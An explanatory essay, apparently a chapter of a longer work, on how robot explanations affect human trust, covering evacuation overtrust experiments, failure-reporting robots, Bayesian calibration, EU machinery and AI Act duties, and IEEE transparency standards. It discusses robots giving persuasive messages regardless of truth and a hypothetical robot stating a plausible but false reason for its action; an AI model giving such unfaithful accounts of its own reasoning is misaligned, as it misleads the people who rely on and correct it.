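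In a second study with 41 people, the network's explanations helped people find the cause significantly more than no explanation did. The researchers found no significant difference between these explanations and their own, but each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the study could easily have missed one. The researchers had also chosen the best of ten networks by its performance on the same twelve office simulations that participants then saw. For remedies, the advantage of the network's explanations over no explanation was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

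### Calibrated trust and overtrust

People's trust in a robot can be badly calibrated in two ways:

| | Robot is reliable here | Robot is unreliable here |
|---|---|---|
| Person relies on it | Calibrated | Overtrust |
| Person does not rely on it | Undertrust | Calibrated |

Overtrust includes accepting a risk because one wrongly believes the robot can do something, according to a definition quoted by Xu, a researcher at Georgia Tech. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018) write in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* that it may soon become a problem in settings such as emergencies and self-driving cars. The operator in Tempe, who was looking at her phone while the car drove, may be an example.

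How reliable is reliable enough depends on what is at stake. Wagner (2018), in *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*, describes a decision to trust as one with three possible outcomes. The best, *a*, is to rely on the robot and have it perform well. The worst, *c*, is to rely on it and have it fail. Managing without the robot gives a result in between, *b*. Wagner requires the person to believe that success is sufficiently likely, without fixing a number. If the person wants the best result on average, relying on the robot makes sense when its probability of success, *p*, satisfies:

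p > (b − c) ÷ (a − c)

If following a robot to a nearby exit is worth 10, using a familiar but slower exit is worth 8, and getting lost is worth 0, the robot is worth following only if it is right more than 80% of the time. For someone who doesn't know any exit, acting without the robot might be worth only 2, so even a robot that is right 30% of the time would be worth following.

Following a poor robot is not always overtrust. In one of Wagner's online experiments, people could earn up to a dollar extra by getting out of a simulated maze quickly. After the robot guided them badly, they tended to report less trust in it but followed it again. Their comments indicated that they thought a bad guide was better than none. Measuring trust only with a questionnaire can therefore fail to show what people will do.

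### Following a faulty robot through smoke

In the best-known experiment on overtrust, Robinette, Li and colleagues had a real robot guide volunteers to a meeting room, then staged a fire to test whether they would follow it out of the building (*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, 2016). Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The 42 volunteers, mostly students, did not know the study's real purpose. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. With some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles.

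While the volunteers were in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had entered the building through a different door, which had exit signs.

In the main comparison, all 26 people followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it guide badly. The researchers then tested more extreme faults with small groups. Five people who had seen the robot break down also followed it, according to Computerworld. In another group, the robot pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and two people still went that way. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit.

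The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure, but there are other possible reasons. The smoke was in the corridor the volunteers had used to enter, so a different route may have seemed sensible. They might also have thought that a robot that was bad at finding a meeting room could still have the emergency exits stored correctly. And some may have guessed that the fire was not real. These possibilities make the experiment weaker evidence that people trust robots blindly, but they don't explain why anyone would head for a blocked, dark room.

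In simulations, people reacted much more strongly to a robot's mistakes. When Wagner's group presented its maze as an emergency in which a character's survival depended on getting out in time, one failure by the robot halved the number of people who chose to follow it. In the version with the cash bonus, the number fell by 30%. It would be risky to assume from such results that people in a burning building will notice a robot's earlier fault and act on it.

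People can overtrust a robot even when it explains nothing, as they did with the evacuation robot. Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous settings must either always work or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*).

### Reasons that gave no information

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested what happens when such a robot does give a reason. In an online simulation of an office, the robot led people to a meeting room by a roundabout route that included a figure of eight. In an emergency that followed, a crowd of animated characters ran one way while the robot pointed the other. The robot displayed one of four messages, each beginning "Excuse me, would you like to follow me":

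| Rest of the message | People who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message at all | 12% |
| Nothing further | 22% |
| Because I am a robot | about 25% |
| Because I am an emergency robot | 32% |
| Because I know the closest exit | 44% |

About 60 people received each message. The figure for no message came from an earlier experiment in the same simulation, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between that group and the others.

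"Because I am a robot" is a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but gives no useful information. Nayyar and colleagues warn that such messages may raise compliance. In their experiment, the rises in compliance were statistically significant for the last two messages but not for this one or the bare request, so the results don't show that any sentence with "because" in it will raise compliance.

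The last message is the most troubling. The two exits were equally far away, so the message gave people no real reason to prefer the robot's exit to the crowd's, even though it sounds like useful information. It also didn't explain the robot's earlier wandering. Yet nearly four times as many people followed the robot when it displayed this message as when it displayed none.

It may have been reasonable for people to believe the message. Somebody who installs a robot in a building would normally make sure its map included the exits, and the participants had no way to check. The responsibility lies mainly with whoever writes a message that the robot displays whether or not it is true.

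In a second experiment with 116 people, the robot gave either the short reason or a long message explaining that it had learned the building's exits and used its camera to find the closest clear one. The long message did not persuade more people than the short reason, and it added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

### Robots that report their own failures

Robinette and colleagues advised that a robot should indicate when it is malfunctioning. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, studied how this affects trust, using a real one-armed TIAGo robot. Each of 54 people worked with the robot on six puzzles, taking turns to place the pieces. In three of the puzzles, the researchers made the robot fail by having it freeze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or move on without grasping the piece.

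After a failure, the robot carried on as if nothing had happened, gave a vague apology that began "Something might have gone wrong with me", or named the fault correctly. When it named a grasping or placing fault, the robot also corrected it. Participants then rated how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

The average trust rating fell from 6.66 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. For grasping and placing faults, both the vague apology and the correct diagnosis led to significantly higher trust than no acknowledgement. For freezing, neither made a significant difference, perhaps because the robot started moving again and finished the job by itself.

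Trust ratings for the vague apology and the correct diagnosis did not differ significantly for any of the faults, even though only the diagnosis came with a repair. The study may have been too small to detect a modest difference. But if people rate a robot about as highly for a vague apology as for an accurate diagnosis, designers who rely on trust ratings have little incentive to provide the diagnosis, even though someone who has to help the robot needs to know, for example, that the gripper did not close.

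It is debatable whether the higher trust was justified. The robot failed just as often whether or not it acknowledged its failures, so it was no more "consistent" when it apologised. But a robot that reports its failures is safer to work with, because people know when to step in. The ratings combined the robot's reliability with its openness about failures. A better measure would be whether participants checked the robot's work when it needed checking and left it alone otherwise.

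### Recovering trust by succeeding

A robot can also regain people's confidence without any explanation. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of a real robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. Unknown to the participants, a person was controlling the arm remotely. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored this confidence as positive for bets on the robot and negative for bets on the coin, so the scores ran from −5 to 5.

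Each person first saw one of eleven videos. Five showed a failure, five showed the same failures followed by a success, and one showed only a success. The average score then changed as follows:

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze, then gave up | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
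| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

The evidence that the five failures had different effects was weak after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.068). There was much stronger evidence that a success at the end of the video made up for the failure. This fits Tabatabaei and colleagues' result on freezing, where the robot also went on to finish its task.

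After two more videos of successes, 95% of all participants favoured the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Those whose first video had shown only a failure still scored lower, at 3.88 against 4.58 for everyone else. It makes sense to rely more on a robot after seeing it succeed, but this is a lot of confidence to have after three attempts. A simple statistical rule for someone with no earlier expectations is:

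estimated chance of success = (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

One failure and two successes give 3/5, or 60%. That is enough to prefer the robot to a coin, but not by much.

The thermos video shows that watching a robot is not always enough to tell whether it has succeeded. Of the people who saw only that failure, 42% said the robot had succeeded, although the water bottle was still on the table. The group's scores did not fall, even though those who had bet on the robot had lost $2 by then. In a home, throwing away someone's thermos would be worse than failing to pick up a bottle. A display that read "object in gripper: water bottle" would have revealed the mistake to anyone who could see the thermos, and given them a good reason to trust the robot less.

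### Liking an explanation and trusting the robot

Researchers often ask people whether they were satisfied with an explanation and whether they trusted the robot, then look for a link between the answers. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports a very strong link. Twelve people, two of them blind or visually impaired and ten wearing blindfolds, held a harness on a real four-legged robot as it led them along a hallway. A language model turned information about nearby obstacles into spoken phrases of up to eight words. In two of the three versions, the model also received the robot's planned route.

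Each person filled in a questionnaire after each of six walks. Satisfaction with the explanations correlated with trust in the robot at 0.949. People were most satisfied when the phrases covered obstacles and the route and came every three seconds. This version scored 3.74 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.26 for one that gave similar information every two seconds. Its trust score was also higher, but that difference was not significant after correction.

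The correlation doesn't show that better explanations led to trust, let alone that the trust was justified. The same people answered both sets of questions right after the same walk, so someone in a good mood or generous with marks would score both highly. The trust questions also asked about the robot's communication, which overlaps with satisfaction. A smooth walk might make people like both the robot and its comments.

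People's trust in a robot can correlate perfectly with their satisfaction with its explanations even when that trust has no connection with the robot's reliability. In a made-up example, three people rate their satisfaction with a robot's explanations as 2, 3 and 4, and their trust in it as 2, 3 and 4. They give the same ratings to a second robot. The correlation is 1 for each robot, and would be even if the first robot were right 95% of the time and the second only half the time.

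The object detector on Young and colleagues' robot missed walls and support beams, and some people had minor collisions with them. The robot's explanations also sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. The two participants who were blind or visually impaired still liked how definite the comments were, and one said that the robot "wasn't guessing". Confident wording can make people feel safe even when the information is wrong.

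The robot's explanations may also have helped people correct their trust in it. One participant noticed that the robot did not always go where it had announced, and was less satisfied with its comments as a result. The comments described the next few metres, so anyone holding the harness could soon feel whether they were true. Other participants said they trusted the robot more when it made the movement it had just announced, which is a much better reason for trust than a confident voice.

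### When an explanation should change trust

These results suggest that an explanation corrects trust when its content depends on whether the robot is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds after the message = odds before × P(message | robot is right) ÷ P(message | robot is wrong)

In Nayyar and colleagues' simulation, the evacuation robot displayed "I know the closest exit" to everyone in one group, whether or not it was true. Because the message was equally likely in both cases, the likelihood ratio was 1. The message could persuade people to trust the robot, but it gave them no evidence for doing so and should not have changed their trust.

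The same formula applies to the cause of a failure. If there are six equally likely causes, one of which is that the object is hidden, the odds of that cause are 1 to 5. Suppose a robot reports "hidden" in 80% of the cases where the object is hidden and 4% of the others. The ratio of these rates is 20, so after the report the odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A person would be right to act on the report but should look before moving anything.

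The vague apology in Tabatabaei and colleagues' study was informative in this sense, because the robot gave it only after a failure. It should have made people more careful about that puzzle piece. If a robot apologised after every action, its apologies would soon become useless.

A faithful explanation would usually have been different if the facts or the decision had been different. But people also have to notice when the content is wrong and be able to do something about it. R5's viewers could see an accurate display and still think the robot was making a map. In the evacuation experiments, anyone who doubted the robot could choose another exit but could not ask why it was pointing the other way.

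To find out whether an explanation corrects trust, researchers need to vary both the explanation and the robot's reliability, and then record what people do. A simple score is the share of people who rely on the robot when it is right minus the share who rely on it when it is wrong. With invented figures, the results might be:

| | Rely when robot is right | Rely when robot is wrong | Difference |
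|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Persuasive explanation | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

In a study that tested only a reliable robot, both explanations would raise reliance by 20 points, so the results would not show a difference between them. None of the experiments above made the full comparison. Robinette and colleagues varied how well the robot had guided people earlier, but it gave no explanations. Nayyar and colleagues varied the explanations given by a robot that always made the same mistakes first.

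Researchers would also have to check that the explanation matches what the robot computed. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of how people and robots interpret each other's beliefs and intentions. By its criteria, all eight assessed whether people found the explanations plausible, and none examined whether the explanations reflected the robot's actual reasoning. The criteria were rough, since any test with people counted as an assessment of plausibility, but the same gap appears in the trust experiments.

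R5 would be a good robot for closing this gap because its display comes straight from its planner. Researchers could disconnect the heat sensor for half of the visitors and ask everyone whether they would rely on the robot to find a person in a dark building. With the sensor disconnected, "Detect Human" would stay unlit even when someone stood in front of the robot. If the display corrects trust, visitors in this group who can see it should be more likely to say no than those who can't.

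## What European law and IEEE standards ask robots to explain

Wortham and colleagues chose to show people R5's drives, but manufacturers of some robots will soon have to offer something similar. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require certain machines to tell operators what they are going to do and why, and to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. The regulation requires the explanation to be comprehensible but does not state that it must be true.

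### Which robots the Machinery Regulation covers

The Regulation defines machinery broadly enough to include robot arms and driverless warehouse trucks. It excludes motor vehicles, so it would not have applied to the car in Tempe. It also excludes aircraft, machines designed for the military or police, machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and household appliances covered by other EU rules on electrical products. The robot that fetches a cup may therefore be excluded, depending on whether it counts as a household appliance.

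Both duties apply only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The Regulation does not explicitly define self-evolving behaviour in technical terms, as Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out. A robot that retrains itself on each day's work surely qualifies. It is much less clear whether a robot with a learned policy qualifies if the manufacturer fixes the policy's weights before sale. The robot's movements vary with the camera image, but the network that produces them stays the same.

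Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* favours a broad reading, in which a pre-trained model may count if it adapts its behaviour during operation. This interpretation is not official, and Intertek, which sells testing, stands to gain from it. But on the narrow reading, the manufacturer of a robot with fixed weights would not have to explain the robot's planned actions to operators, even though its network is just as hard to understand.

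The new rules also don't apply to machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027, so shops and dealers can go on selling them.

### What the two duties require

The duty to explain is in the ergonomics section of Annex III, which lists the mandatory health and safety requirements for design. That section requires manufacturers to minimise the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. One of the principles they must take into account, "where relevant", is that the machine should communicate its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and why".

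This wording covers only the robot's future actions, so it does not help an operator who wants to know why the robot has just stopped. Yet the largest group of questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected concerned what a robot had already done. The wording also covers only operators, whom the Regulation defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, so someone who only works in the same aisle is not entitled to an explanation.

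A separate section on control systems requires software that performs a safety function, such as stopping the robot when someone comes near, to record data on its safety-related decisions. The data must remain available for one year after collection. Another rule requires a five-year log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale. With both records, an investigator should be able to find out which software was running and what it decided, much as the NTSB did from Uber's logs in Tempe.

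Under European Union law, these records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine complies with Annex III when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This rule gives injured workers no right to see them, though a court might order their release under other laws.

Winfield and Jirotka had proposed a broader record in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argued that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and information about the robot's internal state. It would cover the ordinary decisions that lead to many accidents, as well as those of the safety software.

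### One warehouse robot under the new rules

A hypothetical wheeled robot with one arm moves boxes from shelves to pallets. A VLA controls its movements and keeps learning from each day's work, so the phrase "self-evolving" clearly applies. Separate safety software slows or stops the robot when a person comes close. A shift supervisor operates the robot.

Annex III also limits what such a robot may do and requires that people can correct it. Some designs would plainly meet these requirements, and others would plainly fail:

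| Requirement | Plainly complies | Plainly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Communicate planned actions | Before each job, a screen shows that the robot will take box 14 to pallet 3 because order 207 needs it | The screen is blank, or lists joint angles |
| Keep data on safety decisions for one year | The safety software stores each decision to slow, stop or continue, with the readings behind it | The software overwrites its data after 30 days |
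| Stay within the defined task and movement space | The robot stops at the edge of its aisles | The robot learns a short cut through the staff canteen |
| Allow correction at all times to keep the machine safe | A trained person can stop the robot and undo a bad update | Nobody can change anything until the manufacturer's next visit |

The right to correct is limited, because the manufacturer must prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether they come from the operator or from the robot's own learning. The supervisor could therefore close off a shelf, but not shorten the distance at which the robot stops for people. This is a sensible way to handle mistaken corrections, at least for the safety settings.

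The harder case is an explanation that is plausible but false. Suppose an order needs a box of printer paper, and any box will do. The robot is about to pull one from the bottom of a stack, although there is another on top. Its screen shows the reason as "the bottom box is easier to reach". In fact, its network tends to select low boxes because most boxes in its training data were on the floor.

A manufacturer could argue that this complies. The message arrives before the movement, any supervisor can understand it, and "comprehensible" is the only quality the text requires. The section is meant to reduce stress, and a plausible sentence may do that as well as an accurate one. Annex III also says that if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the design only has to approach it as far as possible. The manufacturer might claim that nobody can yet guarantee a faithful reasoning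 trace, given how loosely traces can be tied to movements.

The opposing argument is that a false reason does not communicate "why" the robot is going to act. It could also create a hazard if the supervisor relies on it, and the manufacturer has to assess foreseeable hazards. This seems the better reading, and an authority would probably reject a reason that the manufacturer had made up. The authority would have more trouble with a trace that influences some movements and not others. The text sets no test for whether a trace influences a movement, such as editing the trace to see whether the movement changes.

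Now suppose the stack falls on someone two aisles away. The safety software had found nobody near the robot and correctly recorded a decision to continue. The mistake was the VLA's choice of box, and the recording duty doesn't clearly cover that choice, because the VLA was not performing a safety function. The manufacturer could keep every record the Regulation requires and still have no record of why the robot pulled out the bottom box.

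### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets more detailed duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires instructions that state a system's known limitations and let the organisation using it interpret its output. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a system be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Neither article requires a robot to give its reason before each action, so the Machinery Regulation goes further on that point.

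An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed how these duties apply to robots. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk duties no longer apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's Articles 13 and 14 and its rules on logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the Machinery Regulation's own duties to explain and record.

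Robots outside the machinery rules follow different dates. From 2 August 2028, a year later than lawmakers first planned, the AI Act's duties will apply directly to surgical robots that are high-risk because they are medical devices. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the recitals published with the law (Council of the EU, 2026), the dates moved because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare, and machinery is treated separately to avoid overlapping rules.

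A second amendment, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), concerns digital instructions and declarations of conformity. National representatives confirmed the agreed text in June 2026. The amendment would change how manufacturers supply manuals but would not affect the information a robot gives its operator.

Trade unions objected to the treatment of machinery. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe an imaginary forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, so the driver has to brake at the last moment. The driver gets no explanation, and no record exists that would let the driver or a safety representative find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure. Ståhl and Romani fear that the replacement rules will be weaker, and they want them well before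 2028.

They are only partly right that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Its duties on self-evolving machines are aimed at much the same technology, and it has its own rules against tampering with software. The AI Act's high-risk duties had also not begun to apply to machinery. The delay until August 2028 comes from the general postponement, which would have affected forklifts even if machinery had stayed where it was in the Act.

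But they are right about the uncertainty. The Machinery Regulation's recording duty would help with the forklift only if its braking system counted as self-evolving, and even then the driver and the safety representative would have no right to the data. The Commission's list of duties to carry over also omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to trained, competent people.

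The new requirements may not apply to the warehouse robot's VLA. They will cover high-risk AI, and the classification of AI in machinery depends largely on whether it performs a safety function. The amended AI Act excludes systems used solely for automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger people. A manufacturer would describe the VLA as automation and point to the separate safety software, but the stack's fall is evidence that the VLA's failure could endanger people.

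### The levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

Nobody has yet settled what a "comprehensible" explanation is. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that there are no harmonised standards on AI under the Regulation. Such standards give manufacturers an agreed way to show that they comply with EU law. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, lacks that legal status but offers a scale of transparency levels.

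The standard sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. A designer can use the levels to specify how transparent a new robot should be, and an assessor can use them to check an existing one. The same robot can score high for one group and low for another. For users of the warehouse robot, the levels might work like this:

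| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The robot arrives without instructions |
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, with typical scenarios | A manual explains that the robot stops when someone enters its aisle |
| 2 | Interactive training | A new supervisor practises in a simulated warehouse |
| 3 | On request, a short explanation of the latest activity | The supervisor presses "why?" and learns that the robot stopped for a person in aisle 4 |
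| 4 | On request, an account of what the system would do in a given situation | The supervisor asks about a blocked aisle and learns that the robot would use aisle 5 |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation | The screen shows one line during normal work and more detail when something fails |

Each level describes something an assessor can look for, so two assessors should usually agree on a score. The scale also shows a gap in the Machinery Regulation, because a robot that announced each job in advance but couldn't answer "why did you stop?" might satisfy the Regulation without reaching level 3.

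IEEE 7001 is stricter than the Regulation about truth. It defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour and meaningful to the recipient. The robot's false reason for choosing the bottom box would fail that definition, but an assessor who only checked that the "why?" button produced an answer would miss the failure. MIRIAM, for example, gave the kind of answer level 3 describes, but could have been wrong about the controller.

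None of the levels for users requires a way to correct the robot. A level 5 robot could explain every movement in detail yet give the supervisor no way to tell it that a shelf has moved.

### The shared vocabulary of IEEE 7007

IEEE 7007-2021 defines terms such as "transparency" and "responsibility", which engineers, lawyers and regulators often use to mean different things. The definitions are set out in linked ontologies, written in formal logic with plain-language versions alongside. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) describes these ontologies, which cover ethical norms, data protection, transparency and the handling of violations, and build on a small set of general terms.

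In their example, a head nurse asks a hospital robot why a patient's medicine was late. The ontology represents the nurse as the audience, the late delivery as the concern, and the robot's answer as an explanation that has to address that concern. It then sorts the information behind the answer:

- Intrinsic data is about the robot and its work, such as a record that another nurse cancelled the order.
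- Extrinsic data is about the surroundings, such as the fact that the medicine was out of stock.
- Provenance data shows where the other information came from, such as an inventory file or a nurse's log.

The last kind, provenance data, matters most for correction. If the robot reports that the medicine was out of stock but the nurse can see it in the cupboard, she can tell from the provenance data that the inventory file is wrong. Kay wanted the same kind of record for Jane's newspaper.

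The ontology also separates causing harm from being responsible for it. A care robot might give medicine late because someone assembled a part incorrectly. The ontology can represent the robot's failure as the event that broke an ethical norm and the manufacturer as the responsible party. Under the ontology, a robot acting alone can't be held responsible, because it has no legal personality or moral understanding.

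A robot can use these definitions when making decisions. Houghtaling and colleagues sketch an assistant for flood emergencies with a rule that forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. When the stored facts list an area as unsafe, the rule marks the evacuation action as disabled. A person could read that fact, and correcting it should make the action available again.

The standard leaves it to developers to connect such rules to a real planner, and it doesn't specify which ethical norms to use. Houghtaling and colleagues expect better validation only as people build and use applications. The standard also defines transparency more weakly than IEEE 7001 does, as the extent to which a system discloses the processes or parameters related to its functioning. A manufacturer could meet that definition by disclosing every weight in a VLA, even if this didn't help the head nurse.

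### Would tested physical limits do more for safety?

Many safety engineers would question the value of requiring robots to explain their actions. A robot that moves slowly, presses gently and stops before it reaches anyone is safe to be near even if it can't explain itself. An engineer can measure its speed, force and stopping distance in an afternoon, but there is no agreed test for a good explanation.

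The current standards take this approach. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 to include rules for robots that share space with people. One method is to limit force. The earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, set limits for each part of the body, such as 140 newtons for steady pressure on a hand, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. Another method is to keep the robot far enough away that it can always stop in time:

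```
minimum distance = distance the person walks before the robot has stopped
                 + distance the robot travels before it starts to brake
                 + braking distance
                 + allowances for reach and measurement error
```

The standard allows for a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the warehouse robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, covers 0.15 metres while braking, and needs an extra margin of 0.2 metres. The minimum distance is then 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres. The robot reacts and stops in 0.4 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to read a sentence.

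The European Union has the same priorities as the engineers. Its Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to remove hazards by design first, then add protective measures, and only then inform users about the remaining risks. A manufacturer therefore can't make up for a dangerous robot arm by having it announce its movements. The experiments on trust also support this order, since a confident explanation can lead people to rely on an unreliable robot.

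The objection is right about preventing collisions. But a limit on speed or force restricts how the robot moves, not which job it chooses. The warehouse robot could pull out the bottom box slowly and gently, with nobody within 1.09 metres, and still bring down the stack. A hospital robot could hand over the wrong medicine without exceeding any force limit. In either case, measurements of the movement would not reveal the mistake or why the robot chose that box or medicine.

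The Regulation already forbids actions beyond the robot's defined task, but moving boxes was this robot's task. A rule against pulling boxes from under other boxes would prevent the accident without any explanation, and is probably the best fix once somebody has thought of it. A designer who hadn't foreseen the problem would not have written that rule. A record of why the robot chose the bottom box would help the designer find the right rule, and might show that the robot had made the same choice many times before without an accident.

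Physical limits can also depend on software that people need to inspect, because the robot can keep its distance only from people it detects. Ståhl and Romani's forklift had an emergency brake, which is the kind of protection the objection recommends, but the brake failed. The driver could prevent the collision without knowing why, but an engineer would need to know before letting anyone drive the forklift again.
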